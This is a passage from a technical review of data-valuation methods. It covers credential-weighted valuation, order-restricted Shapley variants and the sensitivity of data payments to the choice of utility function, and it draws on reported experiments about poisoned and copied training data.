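Attackers can fake the credentials that a system trusts. Zahn and colleagues tested this on the Wine dataset, with attackers supplying 30% of the data. Some attackers faked high verification and reputation scores. Others disguised their gradients by choosing easily confused labels and shifting the measurements towards those typical of the false class.

| Attack | Uniform | $q$ alone | Blend | Gate |
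|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Faked credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 9.3% |
| Disguised gradients | 26.1% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Both | 26.1% | 9.0% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

The gate worked because faked credentials removed the positive correlation between $q$ and the external scores. When attackers faked only their credentials, their gradients still looked odd, and the correlation fell to −0.18. In the combined attack their gradients looked normal too, but the correlation across the whole dataset was still only about −0.02. Both figures are below the 0.3 threshold, so the gate stopped using credentials. This fallback also ignores honest contributors' credentials, so fakery still raised the gate's error from 2.2% to 9.3%.

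Zahn and colleagues' claim that the gate never does worse than the best available baseline is too strong. The gate tests credentials by their agreement with $q$, but on Covertype $q$ was worse than uniform weighting, so falling back to $q$ would have increased the error. The gate's check for clean data would also pass all the data unfiltered if all the attackers faked external scores above 0.35 and every honest contributor scored above 0.35 too. Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might evade the gate, and they did not test backdoors.

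### How informative real credentials are

Zahn and colleagues assume, but did not measure, a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between scientific credentials and true quality. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) give a reason for caution in *Nobel and novice*, where they sent reviewers the same paper under different names. When the only name shown was a Nobel laureate's, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when the paper was anonymous and 65% under a little-known author's name. Verification by peer review can therefore partly measure reputation, in which case multiplying $v$ by $r$ counts reputation twice.

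Experiments on language models show that information about sources can help training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that adding each document's web address to the start of its text made training more data-efficient for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Tests with hashed addresses, which hide the site's name, helped show that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Adding quality scores made no noticeable difference.

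In these experiments, the model had to learn for itself what each source was like. The results support recording provenance, meaning where data came from and how people made it, but the experiments did not test whether developers should give trusted sources more weight.

### Weights and marginal contributions

In their experiments, Zahn and colleagues compare ANML with uniform weighting and Krum but do not compute Shapley values, so their results cannot show whether ANML values data better than Data Shapley does. They also state that $w$ is not a marginal contribution. It indicates who supplied good data, while the Shapley value indicates whose data mattered to the model, so an expert's carefully checked dataset can have a high weight even if the model already has a copy of it.

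The formula also still needs a fixed utility function. None of its factors measures how important a contribution is to its field, $q$ depends on one measure of training error, and Zahn and colleagues judge the result by test error. The factors address the criticisms about time and source quality more directly.

One proposal is to multiply each Shapley value by the contributor's weight $w$. In the earlier three-contributor example, the values were 15 for A, 25 for B and 0 for C. If A has a weight of 0.8 and B has 0.4, their adjusted values are 12 and 10. These add up to 22 instead of 40, so the multiplier breaks the efficiency axiom. Rescaling restores the total and gives A about 21.8 and B about 18.2, but A's payment then depends on B's weight.

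Negative values cause a worse problem, because the multiplier shrinks the penalty most for the least trusted contributor. If two contributors each lower the score by 10, a weight of 0.9 gives the trusted one −9, while a weight of 0.1 gives the distrusted one −1. A payment scheme would need a separate rule for harmful data.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies trust earlier in the calculation, using trust weights to change how likely a contributor is to come late in the joining order. The values still add up to the full score because the contributions within any order add up to it.

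### The disadvantage to newcomers

A new contributor starts with a reputation of 0.3 to 0.5, however good the data is. With $v=0.25$ and $r=0.4$, an unchecked submission from a newcomer has an external score of 0.1. Independently reproduced data from a top contributor, with 0.92 for both, scores about 0.85. Newcomers may also find it harder to earn verification. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. It reports that newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see authors' names, after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation.

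Zahn and colleagues propose keeping a newcomer's reputation at 0.4 or above for the first ten contributions and raising it quickly if the data proves good. They also rely on the verification score $q$ to balance credentials with an objective measure. However, $q$ can penalise a newcomer whose honest data is unusual, and the minimum reputation does not correct a low $q$. They did not apply the minimum in their test with experts and novices, but they expect it would narrow the gap between the two groups without much effect on the error.

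The minimum also creates a loophole, because a contributor with a history of bad data has a reputation of 0.1 to 0.3 and could return under a new name to get at least 0.4. Friedman and Resnick (1999) analysed this problem for online communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They proved that when people can change identities freely and sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they earn a reputation.

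An entry fee would make a new name costly, but it would also exclude some honest people. Friedman and Resnick suggest a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community without revealing who they are. A data market that used such certificates could give newcomers a higher starting reputation, because contributors with bad records could not return under new names.

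## The case for restricting the order in which contributions are counted

Shapley values depend only on the scores of coalitions, so two contributors with identical data get equal credit, whether they collected it independently or one copied the other. Some reformers still measure credit by marginal contributions, but instead of averaging over every joining order, they count only the orders that fit how people produced the data.

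Much training data is now made from other training data. *Post-training* adapts a general language model to tasks such as following instructions. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open-source post-training datasets are built from existing ones, for example by rewriting or merging their examples, and that data made entirely from scratch is scarce.

### Copies and services

*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a market in which creators supply raw data and a packager refines it and sells the trained model. Suppose the creators' data scores 40, and the packager adds an exact copy of every example, which leaves the score at 40. In half of all orders, a copy joins before its original and is credited with the original's information. Symmetry gives each copy the same value as its original, and efficiency makes all the values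 add up to 40, so the packager receives 20 for copies that add nothing to the score.

Services cause a different problem. In a later paper, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, consider a label audit, in which someone checks a dataset and corrects its labels. The data alone scores $a$, and the audit raises the score by $\gamma$. The Shapley formula also needs a score $x$ for the audit without any data, and it gives

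$$\phi_{\text{data}} = a + \frac{\gamma - x}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\gamma + x}{2}.$$

Suppose the data alone scores 60, the data and the audit together score 70, and the audit alone scores $x$. The Shapley value gives the data 65 and the audit 5 if $x=0$, but 60 and 10 if $x=10$. Nobody can measure $x$, because an audit needs labels to check, so the payment depends on a made-up number.

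A defender of the Shapley value could answer that zero is the obvious score for the auditor without the data, and that the data deserves half of the extra 10 because the audit would be useless without it. Zheng and colleagues think the auditor should receive the whole improvement. The right score for an impossible coalition is much less obvious in longer chains of production.

### Asymmetric Data Shapley

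An alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, adapts a weighted version of the Shapley value that the game theorists Kalai and Samet introduced in 1987. The market operator first sorts the contributions into ordered groups $G_1, \dots, G_Q$, using records of how people made the model. Raw data might form the first group, data derived from it the second, and a service applied to both the third. Earlier groups always join before later ones, and the method averages over all orders within each group.

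Let $U_{q-1}$ be everything in the groups before $G_q$. The value of a contribution $u$ in $G_q$ is

$$\phi_u = \frac{1}{|G_q|}\sum_{S\subseteq G_q\setminus\{u\}}\binom{|G_q|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(U_{q-1}\cup S\cup\{u\})-v(U_{q-1}\cup S)\right].$$

This is the Shapley formula applied inside one group, with all the earlier groups already present. With only one group, it gives ordinary Data Shapley. With two groups of three contributions each, it uses 36 of the 720 possible orders and needs 15 coalition scores instead of 64.

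Zheng and colleagues prove that for any fixed grouping, this is the only rule that satisfies adapted versions of the four axioms. The values still add up to the full score, as efficiency requires, and linearity still holds. The null player axiom now covers only coalitions that the permitted orders can produce, so a contribution that adds nothing to any of them receives zero, even if it would have been useful alone. Symmetry applies only between members of the same group.

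The values in each group add up to exactly what the group adds to the groups before it:

$$\sum_{u\in G_q}\phi_u = v(U_q)-v(U_{q-1}).$$

In the packager's market, the creators therefore receive 40 and the packager nothing. In the audit example, the data receives 60 and the auditor 10, whatever the value of $x$. The same rule applies to identical data that enters at different stages of training.

But the rule can give early contributors too little credit. Suppose unlabelled data scores 0, labelling without data also scores 0, and the labelled data scores 70. Asymmetric Data Shapley gives the labeller 70 and the owner of the data nothing, while the ordinary Shapley value gives them 35 each. Restricting the order protects the credit for original data when later data could replace it, but reduces that credit when the original becomes useful only through later work. The market could value the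 labelled dataset as a single contribution, but the owner and the labeller would then need another way to divide the 70.

### Experiments on production order

Zheng and colleagues generated 100 artificial markets, each with three bundles of raw data. Adding one set of exact copies cut the raw data's ordinary Shapley value to half its original level, and adding a second set cut it to a third. The raw data's value under Asymmetric Data Shapley did not change. When they added new examples of an under-represented class, the model improved, but the ordinary Shapley value assigned most of the gain to the raw data and almost none to the new examples. These results mainly illustrate the definitions, since the group formula guarantees that useless copies receive zero and useful additions receive the improvement they make.

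A second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two contributors supplied overlapping collections of images, and some of the shared images had conflicting labels. A deduplication service kept one version of each repeated image it found, and another provider then copied the cleaned dataset. Zheng and colleagues calculated ordinary Shapley values under four assumptions about coalitions that could not arise in this process. The table shows average values over 100 markets, measured as accuracy above a baseline of 0.5.

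| Rule and assumption | Two contributors | Deduplication | Redundant copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: train on whatever is present | 0.235 | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Shapley: ignore everything after the first incomplete group | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Shapley: add any missing earlier contributions | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Shapley: give impossible coalitions the baseline score | 0.423 | 0.042 | −0.085 |
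| Asymmetric Data Shapley: any of the four | 0.366 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

The copy's Shapley value ranges from −0.085 to 0.144, although the data and the finished model stay the same. This is better evidence of arbitrariness than the audit example, where one assumption is clearly the most natural. Still, the first assumption in the table requires little invention, because anyone could train a model on the copy alone. The objection to a coalition containing only the copy is that the copy could never have existed without the original.

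The most informative experiment tested whether restricting the order leads to better choices of data. Zheng and colleagues ran 100 markets on each of three datasets: census records, handwritten digits and handwritten letters. In each market, an organisation that owned some raw data chose additional examples from a pool derived from it. They ranked the derived examples by each method, then added the best or removed the worst. Rankings from Asymmetric Data Shapley generally gave higher average accuracy on separate test data than rankings from ordinary Shapley values or leave-one-out, or random rankings. The organisation gained nothing from examples that repeated its raw data, but ordinary Shapley values still gave those examples credit for the repeated information.

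Zheng and colleagues also simulated an organisation buying data to fine-tune four language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. In each of 30 rounds, it bought one of three sets of 50 product ratings. Between 30% and 90% of the ratings in each set came from the wrong model of consumer preferences. For all four models, buying the set with the highest Asymmetric Data Shapley value led to a lower final error than choosing by leave-one-out or at random. However, the three sets on offer formed a single group, so the method was the ordinary Shapley value calculated from the current state of the model. The experiment therefore does not test the restriction on order within a round.

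### The Priority-Aware Shapley Value

Ordered groups cannot represent every history. Suppose one dataset derives from A and another from B, and A and B are unrelated. Putting A and B in the first group and the two derivatives in the second would require B to be counted before A's derivative, even though neither depends on the other. The Priority-Aware Shapley Value, which Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, accepts any set of rules of the form "A comes before B", as long as the rules do not form a cycle. It also gives each contributor $i$ a weight $\lambda_i$ to reflect trust, cost or legal risk.

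The probability of a permitted order $\pi$ is

$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the contributor in place $t$. The set $M_t$ contains the contributors who could come last among the first $t$, because none of the others in those places has to follow them. A larger weight makes a contributor more likely to come late. The factor $|M_t|$, the number of candidates, ensures that equal weights make every permitted order equally likely. Weights can never override the rules.

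Suppose an owner's data scores 60, and D and E each derive data from it. Adding only D's data raises the score to 70, adding only E's raises it to 65, and adding both raises it to 72. The owner always joins first and receives 60. With equal weights, D receives 8.5 and E receives 3.5. If the market distrusts E and gives E three times D's weight, E comes last three quarters of the time, so D receives 9.25 and E receives 2.75.

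A larger weight can also raise a contributor's value. If D's and E's data work better together and raise the score to 80, the same change in weights increases E's value from 7.5 to 8.75. Lee and colleagues intend late contributors to keep credit for data that complements what is already there. But a market that assigns larger weights to less trusted contributors could pay some of them more as a result.

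### The MNIST experiment with a copier and a poisoner

Lee and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with eight providers, each supplying 100 images:

- An owner supplied original images.
- An augmenter supplied altered versions of them, for example rotated or blurred.
- Four generators supplied synthetic images from AI models trained on the owner's or the augmenter's images.
- A copier took half its images from the owner and half from the augmenter.
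- A poisoner copied images in the same way but gave them random wrong labels.

The utility was the accuracy of a 20-nearest-neighbour classifier. The order rules put the owner's images first and all derived images after their sources. In the weighted version shown below, the augmenter had a weight of 32, the copier and poisoner 1,024, and everyone else 1. Lee and colleagues valued each image separately and added up the values for each provider.

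| Provider | Ordinary Shapley | Order rules only | Order rules and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.096 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Augmenter | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.055 |
| Four generators together | 0.495 | 0.206 | 0.241 |
| Copier | 0.085 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Poisoner | 0.018 | −0.014 | −0.009 |

The ordinary Shapley value gave the owner less than the augmenter or any single generator, although all their images derived from the owner's. It also gave the poisoner a small positive value. Lee and colleagues trace part of this credit to small coalitions. A coalition of 100 images has only about ten of each digit, so a vote of 20 neighbours must include images of other digits. In such a coalition, even copied or mislabelled images can make the vote more reliable. The order rules exclude many of these cases by counting the copier and the poisoner only after the images they copied.

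On MNIST, the order rules alone made the poisoner's value negative, and the weights brought it slightly closer to zero. On CIFAR10, the order rules alone left the poisoner's value at 0.004, and only the larger weights lowered it to −0.003. But those weights also raised the copier's value from about −0.005 to 0.002.

The experiment assumes that information about who copied from whom and whom to distrust is already available. Lee and colleagues created the copier and the poisoner themselves, so they knew to give both large weights. Their results show how this information changes the credit, but a real market would need another source for it.

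### Who declares the order

The ordinary Shapley value lets a market pay contributors without knowing who came first. Both reforms make payment depend on that order, which gives contributors a reason to dispute it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself stop people from manipulating timestamps, provenance records or the way they divide their work into separate contributions. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists several basic questions about keeping such records that remain unsettled, including what to log, in how much detail and how to protect it from tampering.

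Trust weights are even harder to justify. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that organisations do not routinely collect scores for trustworthiness, originality or legal risk, and that precedence is often a matter of degree. For example, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS treats papers that appeared before 1 March 2026 as prior work for its 2026 meeting and later ones as concurrent, even when two papers appeared only a day or two apart.

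Their generalised method therefore allows orders that break a rule but makes them less likely. Each rule has a strength, and $V(\pi)$ is the total strength of the rules that order $\pi$ breaks. When all contributors have the same weight,

$$p(\pi)\propto e^{-\beta V(\pi)}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary Shapley value, and a very large $\beta$ allows only the orders that break the rules least. The method also works when the rules form a cycle, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

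The person doing the valuation still has to choose $\beta$ and the weights, and these choices can greatly change the resulting values. Lee and colleagues valued 20 older language models by how much each improved a combined answer. They took the order rules from people's votes between pairs of models and used the weights to favour open-source models. GPT-4, a proprietary model, had a value of 1.26 with neither adjustment, 6.85 with strong order rules and 1.05 when both adjustments were strong. Lee and colleagues say that the correct balance cannot be determined from the data, so they recommend reporting a range of results instead of a single number.

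Supporters of order rules can reply that the ordinary Shapley value also rests on an assumption, that all contributors are peers. In the deduplication experiment, treating them as peers required scores for coalitions that could not have arisen, and the choice of scores changed everyone's payment. Contributors can at least inspect and challenge an explicit order. Zheng and colleagues want markets to base the order on records that outsiders can audit, such as service logs and saved versions of the model, and to fix it before anyone sees the resulting values. Where no order is defensible, they recommend ordinary Data Shapley.

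Contributors may not need to verify every rule with equal care. Lee and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts income from 12 facts about a person, such as age and education. They treated the facts as the players and changed the order rules one at a time. Most changes shifted the values by less than 5% overall, but a few shifted them much more. A data market could use the same test to find the rules that most need checking. This argument is strongest for a company with complete logs of its own production process. It is weaker when rival suppliers each claim to have had the data first, because a single rule then determines who gets paid.

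### Uncertain orders

Zheng and colleagues offer two ways to handle incomplete records. If the evidence supports a probability for each possible grouping, the market can average the values over the groupings. If it supports only a range of probabilities, the market can calculate each contributor's lowest and highest values.

In the first example of this report, A's data scores 10 alone, B's scores 20 and together they score 40. If A comes first, A receives 10 and B receives 30. If B comes first, they receive 20 each. Suppose we can tell from the records only that A came first with a probability between 60% and 90%. A's value is then between 11 and 14, and B's is between 26 and 29. The market could pay them 11 and 26 immediately and keep the other 3 in reserve until it has better evidence.

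For two neighbouring groups $G$ and $H$ that follow the contributions in $U$, the amount that depends on their order is the absolute value of

$$I = v(U\cup G)+v(U\cup H)-v(U)-v(U\cup G\cup H).$$

Multiplying this amount by the width of the probability range gives the uncertainty in each group's total. For A and B, $I$ is −10 and the probability range is 0.3 wide, so the uncertainty is 3. The negative sign means that their data is complementary, and each earns more by coming second. For an original and an exact copy that score 40 whether used separately or together, $I$ is 40, so the same gap in the records gives an uncertainty of 12. The uncertainty is therefore greatest when data is copied, which is also when the restriction on order matters most.

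Better records can narrow these ranges. Zheng and colleagues simulated three services (label correction, deduplication and the restoration of missing features) running in varying orders. In the version with the most duplicated data, logs from 400 past runs reduced the average width of the services' ranges from 0.020 to 0.006 and the reserve from 3.6% to 1.1% of the total. These ranges describe average credit over many runs of the same process, so they would not settle a dispute about which of two suppliers had a particular dataset first.

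## Whether one utility function can settle what data is worth

Changing the joining order redistributes the credit for a score, but someone still has to choose the utility function that produces the score. Zahn and colleagues call the need for one fixed utility function a defect because the value of a contribution differs between fields. Defenders of the method regard the function as a choice for the method's users.

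### The physics and chemistry tests

Suppose a company trains a scientific model on two datasets, P and Q, and tests it separately on physics and chemistry. The datasets have these Shapley values:

| Dataset | Physics test | Chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 10 |
| Q | 0 | 20 |

The company combines the tests by giving physics a weight of $w$, between 0 and 1, and chemistry a weight of $1-w$. Linearity then gives the combined values:

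$$\phi_P = 30w + 10(1-w) = 10 + 20w, \qquad \phi_Q = 20(1-w).$$

If only chemistry counts, P earns 10 and Q earns 20. With equal weights, P earns 20 and Q earns 10. The ranking flips at $w = 0.25$, where each earns 15. The values always sum to 30, so changing the weight raises one supplier's value and lowers the other's by the same amount.

Shapley values can represent differences between fields, since the company can calculate a separate value for each test. But it has to pay each supplier a single sum, which requires weighting the tests. The four axioms hold for any choice of weights, so they give no reason to prefer one.

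The same problem arises with any number of datasets and tests. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) represents each piece of data as a point whose coordinates are its values on the separate tests. P lies at (30, 10) and Q at (0, 20). The weights given to the tests define a direction, and the data that lies furthest in that direction ranks highest. As the weights change, the direction turns and pairs of points swap places in the ranking.

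The robustness score is the average angle the direction can turn before a chosen number of pairs have swapped, divided by 45 degrees, the largest possible average. A score near 1 means the ranking hardly depends on the weights, and a score near 0 means a small change in the weights reorders it. Anyone who already has the values for each test can calculate the score without training more models.

A robustness score is useful, for example, when a developer fine-tunes a language model to be both helpful and harmless. The developer may save computation by training later models only on the most valuable examples. If the developer then decides to put more weight on harmlessness, a low robustness score means they may need to select different examples and train again.

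### When reasonable metrics disagree

Often nobody is trying to balance two goals, and several metrics would suit the task equally well. Tamine and colleagues compared accuracy with the F1 score introduced earlier, here applied to positive cases instead of planted errors. They valued 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, using logistic regression and 50 test examples. The random joining orders were the same for both metrics, so only the metric differed.

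The table shows how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings.

| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2Dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

The choice of metric barely matters on the Breast dataset, but on Credit, the examples with the highest Shapley values under accuracy tend to have low ones under F1. With only 50 test examples, a single changed prediction moves accuracy by two percentage points, so larger test sets might give steadier rankings.

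Banzhaf rankings were steadier on every dataset except Pol. Tamine and colleagues attribute this to the Banzhaf value's emphasis on medium-sized coalitions. On Titanic, these are the coalitions in which an example's effects on the true positive rate and on the rate of positive predictions agree most closely. Both metrics depend on these two rates.

The advantage does not extend to every metric. Log-loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the right answer. When Tamine and colleagues compared accuracy with log-loss, the correlation on the CPU dataset was 0.55 for Shapley values and −0.53 for Banzhaf values. On the Breast dataset, it was −0.59 for Shapley and 0.18 for Banzhaf.

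The utility function depends on the learning algorithm as well as the metric. With accuracy as the metric, Shapley rankings from logistic regression and from a small neural network had average correlations between 0.62 and 0.82 on four datasets. Tamine and colleagues conclude that the algorithm matters less than the metric. Their figures clearly support this for Titanic, but on the other three datasets, changing the algorithm altered the ranking at least as much as switching from accuracy to F1 did.

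Some choices of utility hardly matter. For tasks that predict a number, Tamine and colleagues mixed two common measures, squared error and absolute error, in varying proportions. The robustness score was 0.99 for a diabetes dataset and for house prices in Ames, Iowa, but about 0.7 for house prices in California. A data market would need to check how much the choice matters for its own data.

### What the task leaves open

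Tian and colleagues argue that utility functions in machine learning are not arbitrary, because they come from the data and models of a task. Diehl and Wilson had already argued in 2025 that a task leaves much of the utility function unspecified. The task requires only that the algorithm produce a certain model from the full dataset, but computing Shapley values also requires scores for smaller datasets that nobody planned to use. Diehl and Wilson examine three choices that can change the Shapley values without changing the finished model.

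Analysts must decide how to score very small coalitions. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. Ordinary regression has no unique solution for coalitions of fewer than 100 records. The analyst could switch to ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and works with any number of records, or score these coalitions as if they contained no data. Diehl and Wilson found that the OpenDataVal software ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default, whatever the dataset.

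This can change payments even in a small game. In the first example of this report, A's data scores 10 alone, B's scores 20 and both together score 40, which gives Shapley values of 15 for A and 25 for B. If the analyst decides that either contributor's data alone is too little to train on and sets both solo scores to zero, A and B receive 20 each.

The scale of the score is another choice that can change how credit is divided. Squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, so a developer who only wants the best model can use either. But suppose a model has a squared error of 100 without data, 4 with X's data, 36 with Y's data and 4 with both. Measured by the reduction in squared error, X earns two thirds of the credit and Y one third. The square roots are 10, 2, 6 and 2, and measured by the reduction in these, X earns three quarters and Y one quarter.

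The cost of different errors is also open to debate. A hospital may not know exactly how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient than to miss a sick one. A metric called net benefit makes this judgement explicit:

$$\text{NB} = T - \frac{p}{1-p}F,$$

where $T$ is the rate of true positives, $F$ is the rate of false positives and $p$ sets their relative cost. At $p = 0.5$, $T$ and $F$ have equal weight. At $p = 0.6$, $F$ has one and a half times the weight of $T$.

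### How far payouts move

Diehl and Wilson tested these choices one at a time on three classification tasks and two regression tasks, favouring medical and social data. They varied the size below which a coalition counted as empty, from zero to a tenth of the dataset. For regression they compared squared error with its square root, and for classification they tried 100 values of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6. They found each person's highest and lowest payouts as multiples of the average payout.

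Most people's payouts under the Shapley value were sensitive to these choices. On the credit dataset, the treatment of small coalitions alone could move the median person's payout by about five times the average payout, and some people's by as much as 15 times. These figures compare each person's own best and worst cases, and no single choice gives everyone their best. Measuring changes against the average payout also makes them look large, because negative values reduce that average. Diehl and Wilson also found that a valuator could raise the total for a random group containing a tenth of the data, so members' gains and losses did not cancel out.

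Decisions about which data to keep changed less. Across all the datasets and choices, the utility function determined whether a filter that drops the lowest-valued 10% would keep or remove between 2% and 5% of examples. This may be acceptable to a developer cleaning a large dataset, but it is more serious for a contributor who gets paid only if the data is kept.

The Banzhaf value was much steadier than the Shapley value when Diehl and Wilson changed how small coalitions were treated. With 1,000 records, coalitions of fewer than 100 have a tenth of the weight in the Shapley value but almost none in the Banzhaf value, because nearly all possible coalitions contain around half the data. But Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when they changed the scale of the score or the penalty for errors.

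Leave-one-out never uses small coalitions, so how they are treated cannot affect its values. Its ranking also stays the same under any change of scale that keeps models in the same order, because the example whose removal leaves the worst model always ranks first. The sizes of the values can change, and so can the ranking if a new metric orders the models differently. When used to set payments, leave-one-out can still pay nothing for duplicated data.

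### Choosing a utility function to favour someone

A biased valuator can exploit this freedom with little extra computation. Most of the computation in valuation goes into training models on different coalitions, and many alternative utility functions can reuse the same models. The valuator can try several defensible options, pick the one that pays a favoured group most, and present it as the natural choice. Each option looks reasonable on its own, so the manipulation is hard to detect.

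Diehl and Wilson give algorithms for this search. For small coalitions, the valuator records the average score at each coalition size, with and without a given example. The example's value is a weighted sum of the differences between these averages. To test another cut-off, the valuator replaces the averages below it with the score for no data and recomputes the sum, without training anything.

Changing the cost of errors is even easier. Net benefit is a straight-line function of the relative cost $p/(1-p)$, and by linearity so is any group's total value. The group's best option is therefore at one end of the permitted range. The same is true of the physics and chemistry tests. If the company may choose any $w$ between 0.2 and 0.5, a manager who wants to help Q picks 0.2, which gives Q 16 instead of the 10 it would get at 0.5.

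Diehl and Wilson prove that these searches need only a modest number of extra scores compared with what an exact valuation requires. Their proofs cover valuations by full calculation or by sampling, but not the shortcut formulas for nearest-neighbour models. Honest valuators can use the same algorithms to find out how much their results depend on a given choice.

How the data is prepared can also affect its value. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, removed some entries from nine datasets and compared 12 ways of handling the gaps, such as inserting the average or deleting incomplete rows. The values changed even for examples with no missing entries. For a dataset on contraceptive choice, Shapley rankings under two methods had a correlation of only 0.32. A buyer who controls the preparation can therefore influence the payments before anyone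 discusses the metric.

### Noise in the validation set

Even if everyone agrees on the algorithm and the metric, the values still depend on the validation set. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* tests the effect of adding random noise to the validation examples, as their owner might do to protect privacy, while keeping the training data and the model fixed. It uses KNN-Shapley, a version of the Shapley value for nearest-neighbour classifiers, with five neighbours.

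As the noise increased, the values shrank towards zero and fewer stayed positive. The same pattern appeared in artificial data and in a real dataset of credit-card defaults. If noise lowers the model's score, the efficiency axiom requires the average value to fall too. A uniform fall would not affect how contributors share a fixed payment. The change in which examples have positive values matters more, because a market might pay only for those.

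The researchers trace the effect to changes in each validation example's nearest neighbours. Moving an example slightly can bring different training examples closest to it, and these then receive the credit or blame for its prediction. What happens next depends on where the validation example lies:

- Near a boundary between classes, the neighbours have mixed labels. Noise makes positive and negative contributions cancel out, which narrows the spread of the values.
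- Away from a boundary, the prediction usually stays the same, but the credit for it becomes less concentrated and fewer training examples end up with a positive value.

In tests with two validation examples, the number of positive values fell by about 700 when both examples were away from a boundary and by about 300 to 500 otherwise.

The researchers propose a correction that treats the two kinds of validation example separately. It stretches the noisy values until their spread matches that of the clean values, then shifts them all until the share of positive values matches too. On artificial data and six real datasets, covering subjects from speech to credit, the corrected values were similar to the clean ones in spread and in the share that were positive. But the correction is designed to match these two statistics, so the match does not show that each contributor gets the right value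 back. The correction also requires the values from the clean validation set, which a market could use directly if it had them.

### Replacing the validation set

Defining the goal with a small, clean validation set is still standard. *CAVA* (2026) notes this for methods that value data by its similarity to that set. *LAVA* (Just and Kang, 2023) is one such method, developed to avoid choosing a learning algorithm. It measures the distance between the training and validation data, and values each example by its effect on that distance. This suits a buyer who has not yet decided which model to train, but it makes the choice of validation set even more important.

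*Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* proposes cross-validation, which holds back parts of the training data in turn and tests models on them, so it needs no separate clean set. However, the contributors' own data then becomes the standard, so a supplier of a large share of the data also has a large influence on what counts as good performance.

Parties in a data market have difficulty agreeing on a common validation set, so *Distributionally Robust Data Valuation* (2024) values data by how much it improves a model's worst-case performance across a range of possible conditions. Calculating this directly is infeasible, so the method uses the change in the trained model as a substitute. *Eigen-Value* (2025) describes such methods as still too computationally demanding for practical data markets and proposes one that needs less computation.

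Suppose that the company takes the lower of its physics and chemistry test scores as its utility, and that the contributions of P and Q to each score add up. P alone then scores 10, Q alone scores 0 and both together score 30, so the Shapley values are 20 for P and 10 for Q. With this worst-case rule, the company no longer has to choose a weight, but it has decided to care only about its weaker subject, and it still has to decide which subjects to test.

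### Distributional Shapley

Ghorbani and colleagues designed Distributional Shapley because a value calculated in a seller's dataset may not hold in a buyer's. The method assumes that both datasets come from the same underlying distribution, $\mathcal{D}$. It averages an example's Shapley value over all the datasets of size $m$ that could contain it, if the other examples came from $\mathcal{D}$ at random. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that this equals the example's average marginal contribution to a random dataset of random size:

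$$\nu(z) = \mathbb{E}_{k,S}\left[U(S\cup\{z\}) - U(S)\right].$$

Here $z$ is the example, $U$ is the utility function, $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $m$, and $S$ contains $k-1$ random examples from $\mathcal{D}$. To estimate the value, one repeatedly draws a dataset $S$, trains a model on it with and without $z$, and averages the differences in $U$.

They tested the idea with a simulated broker and several buyers on four kinds of data. Each buyer held 100 or 500 examples and considered buying the same number from the broker, who set values without seeing the buyer's data. The buyers then calculated ordinary Shapley values for the purchased examples combined with their own. The broker's and buyers' rankings generally agreed well. Where the correlation was only about 0.6, the broker and the buyers still agreed on the value of the purchase as a whole.

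Ghorbani and colleagues also prove that similar distributions give similar values if the utility function is stable enough, but this guarantee can be weak for large datasets. If the effect of replacing one example falls in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the dataset, their limit on the change in value stays almost constant as $m$ grows. The average value itself falls in proportion to $1/m$, so the limit could allow a change that looks small but is larger than most of the values.

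Distributional Shapley still requires someone to fix the utility function, the distribution and the size $m$. The size is the easiest to handle, because the calculations for one $m$ also provide estimates for every smaller $m$. A broker could therefore list different values for small and large buyers. The distribution is harder, since a hospital with unusual patients may not resemble the broker's typical customer.

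Averaging over datasets does not settle how to weigh physics against chemistry, because each dataset still needs a score. The choice of utility can also work against unusual data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that when the task is to estimate an average, an example receives more than an equal share of the value only if it is closer to the true mean than examples typically are. Someone with accurate but unusual data would therefore earn less.

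### Agreeing on the utility function

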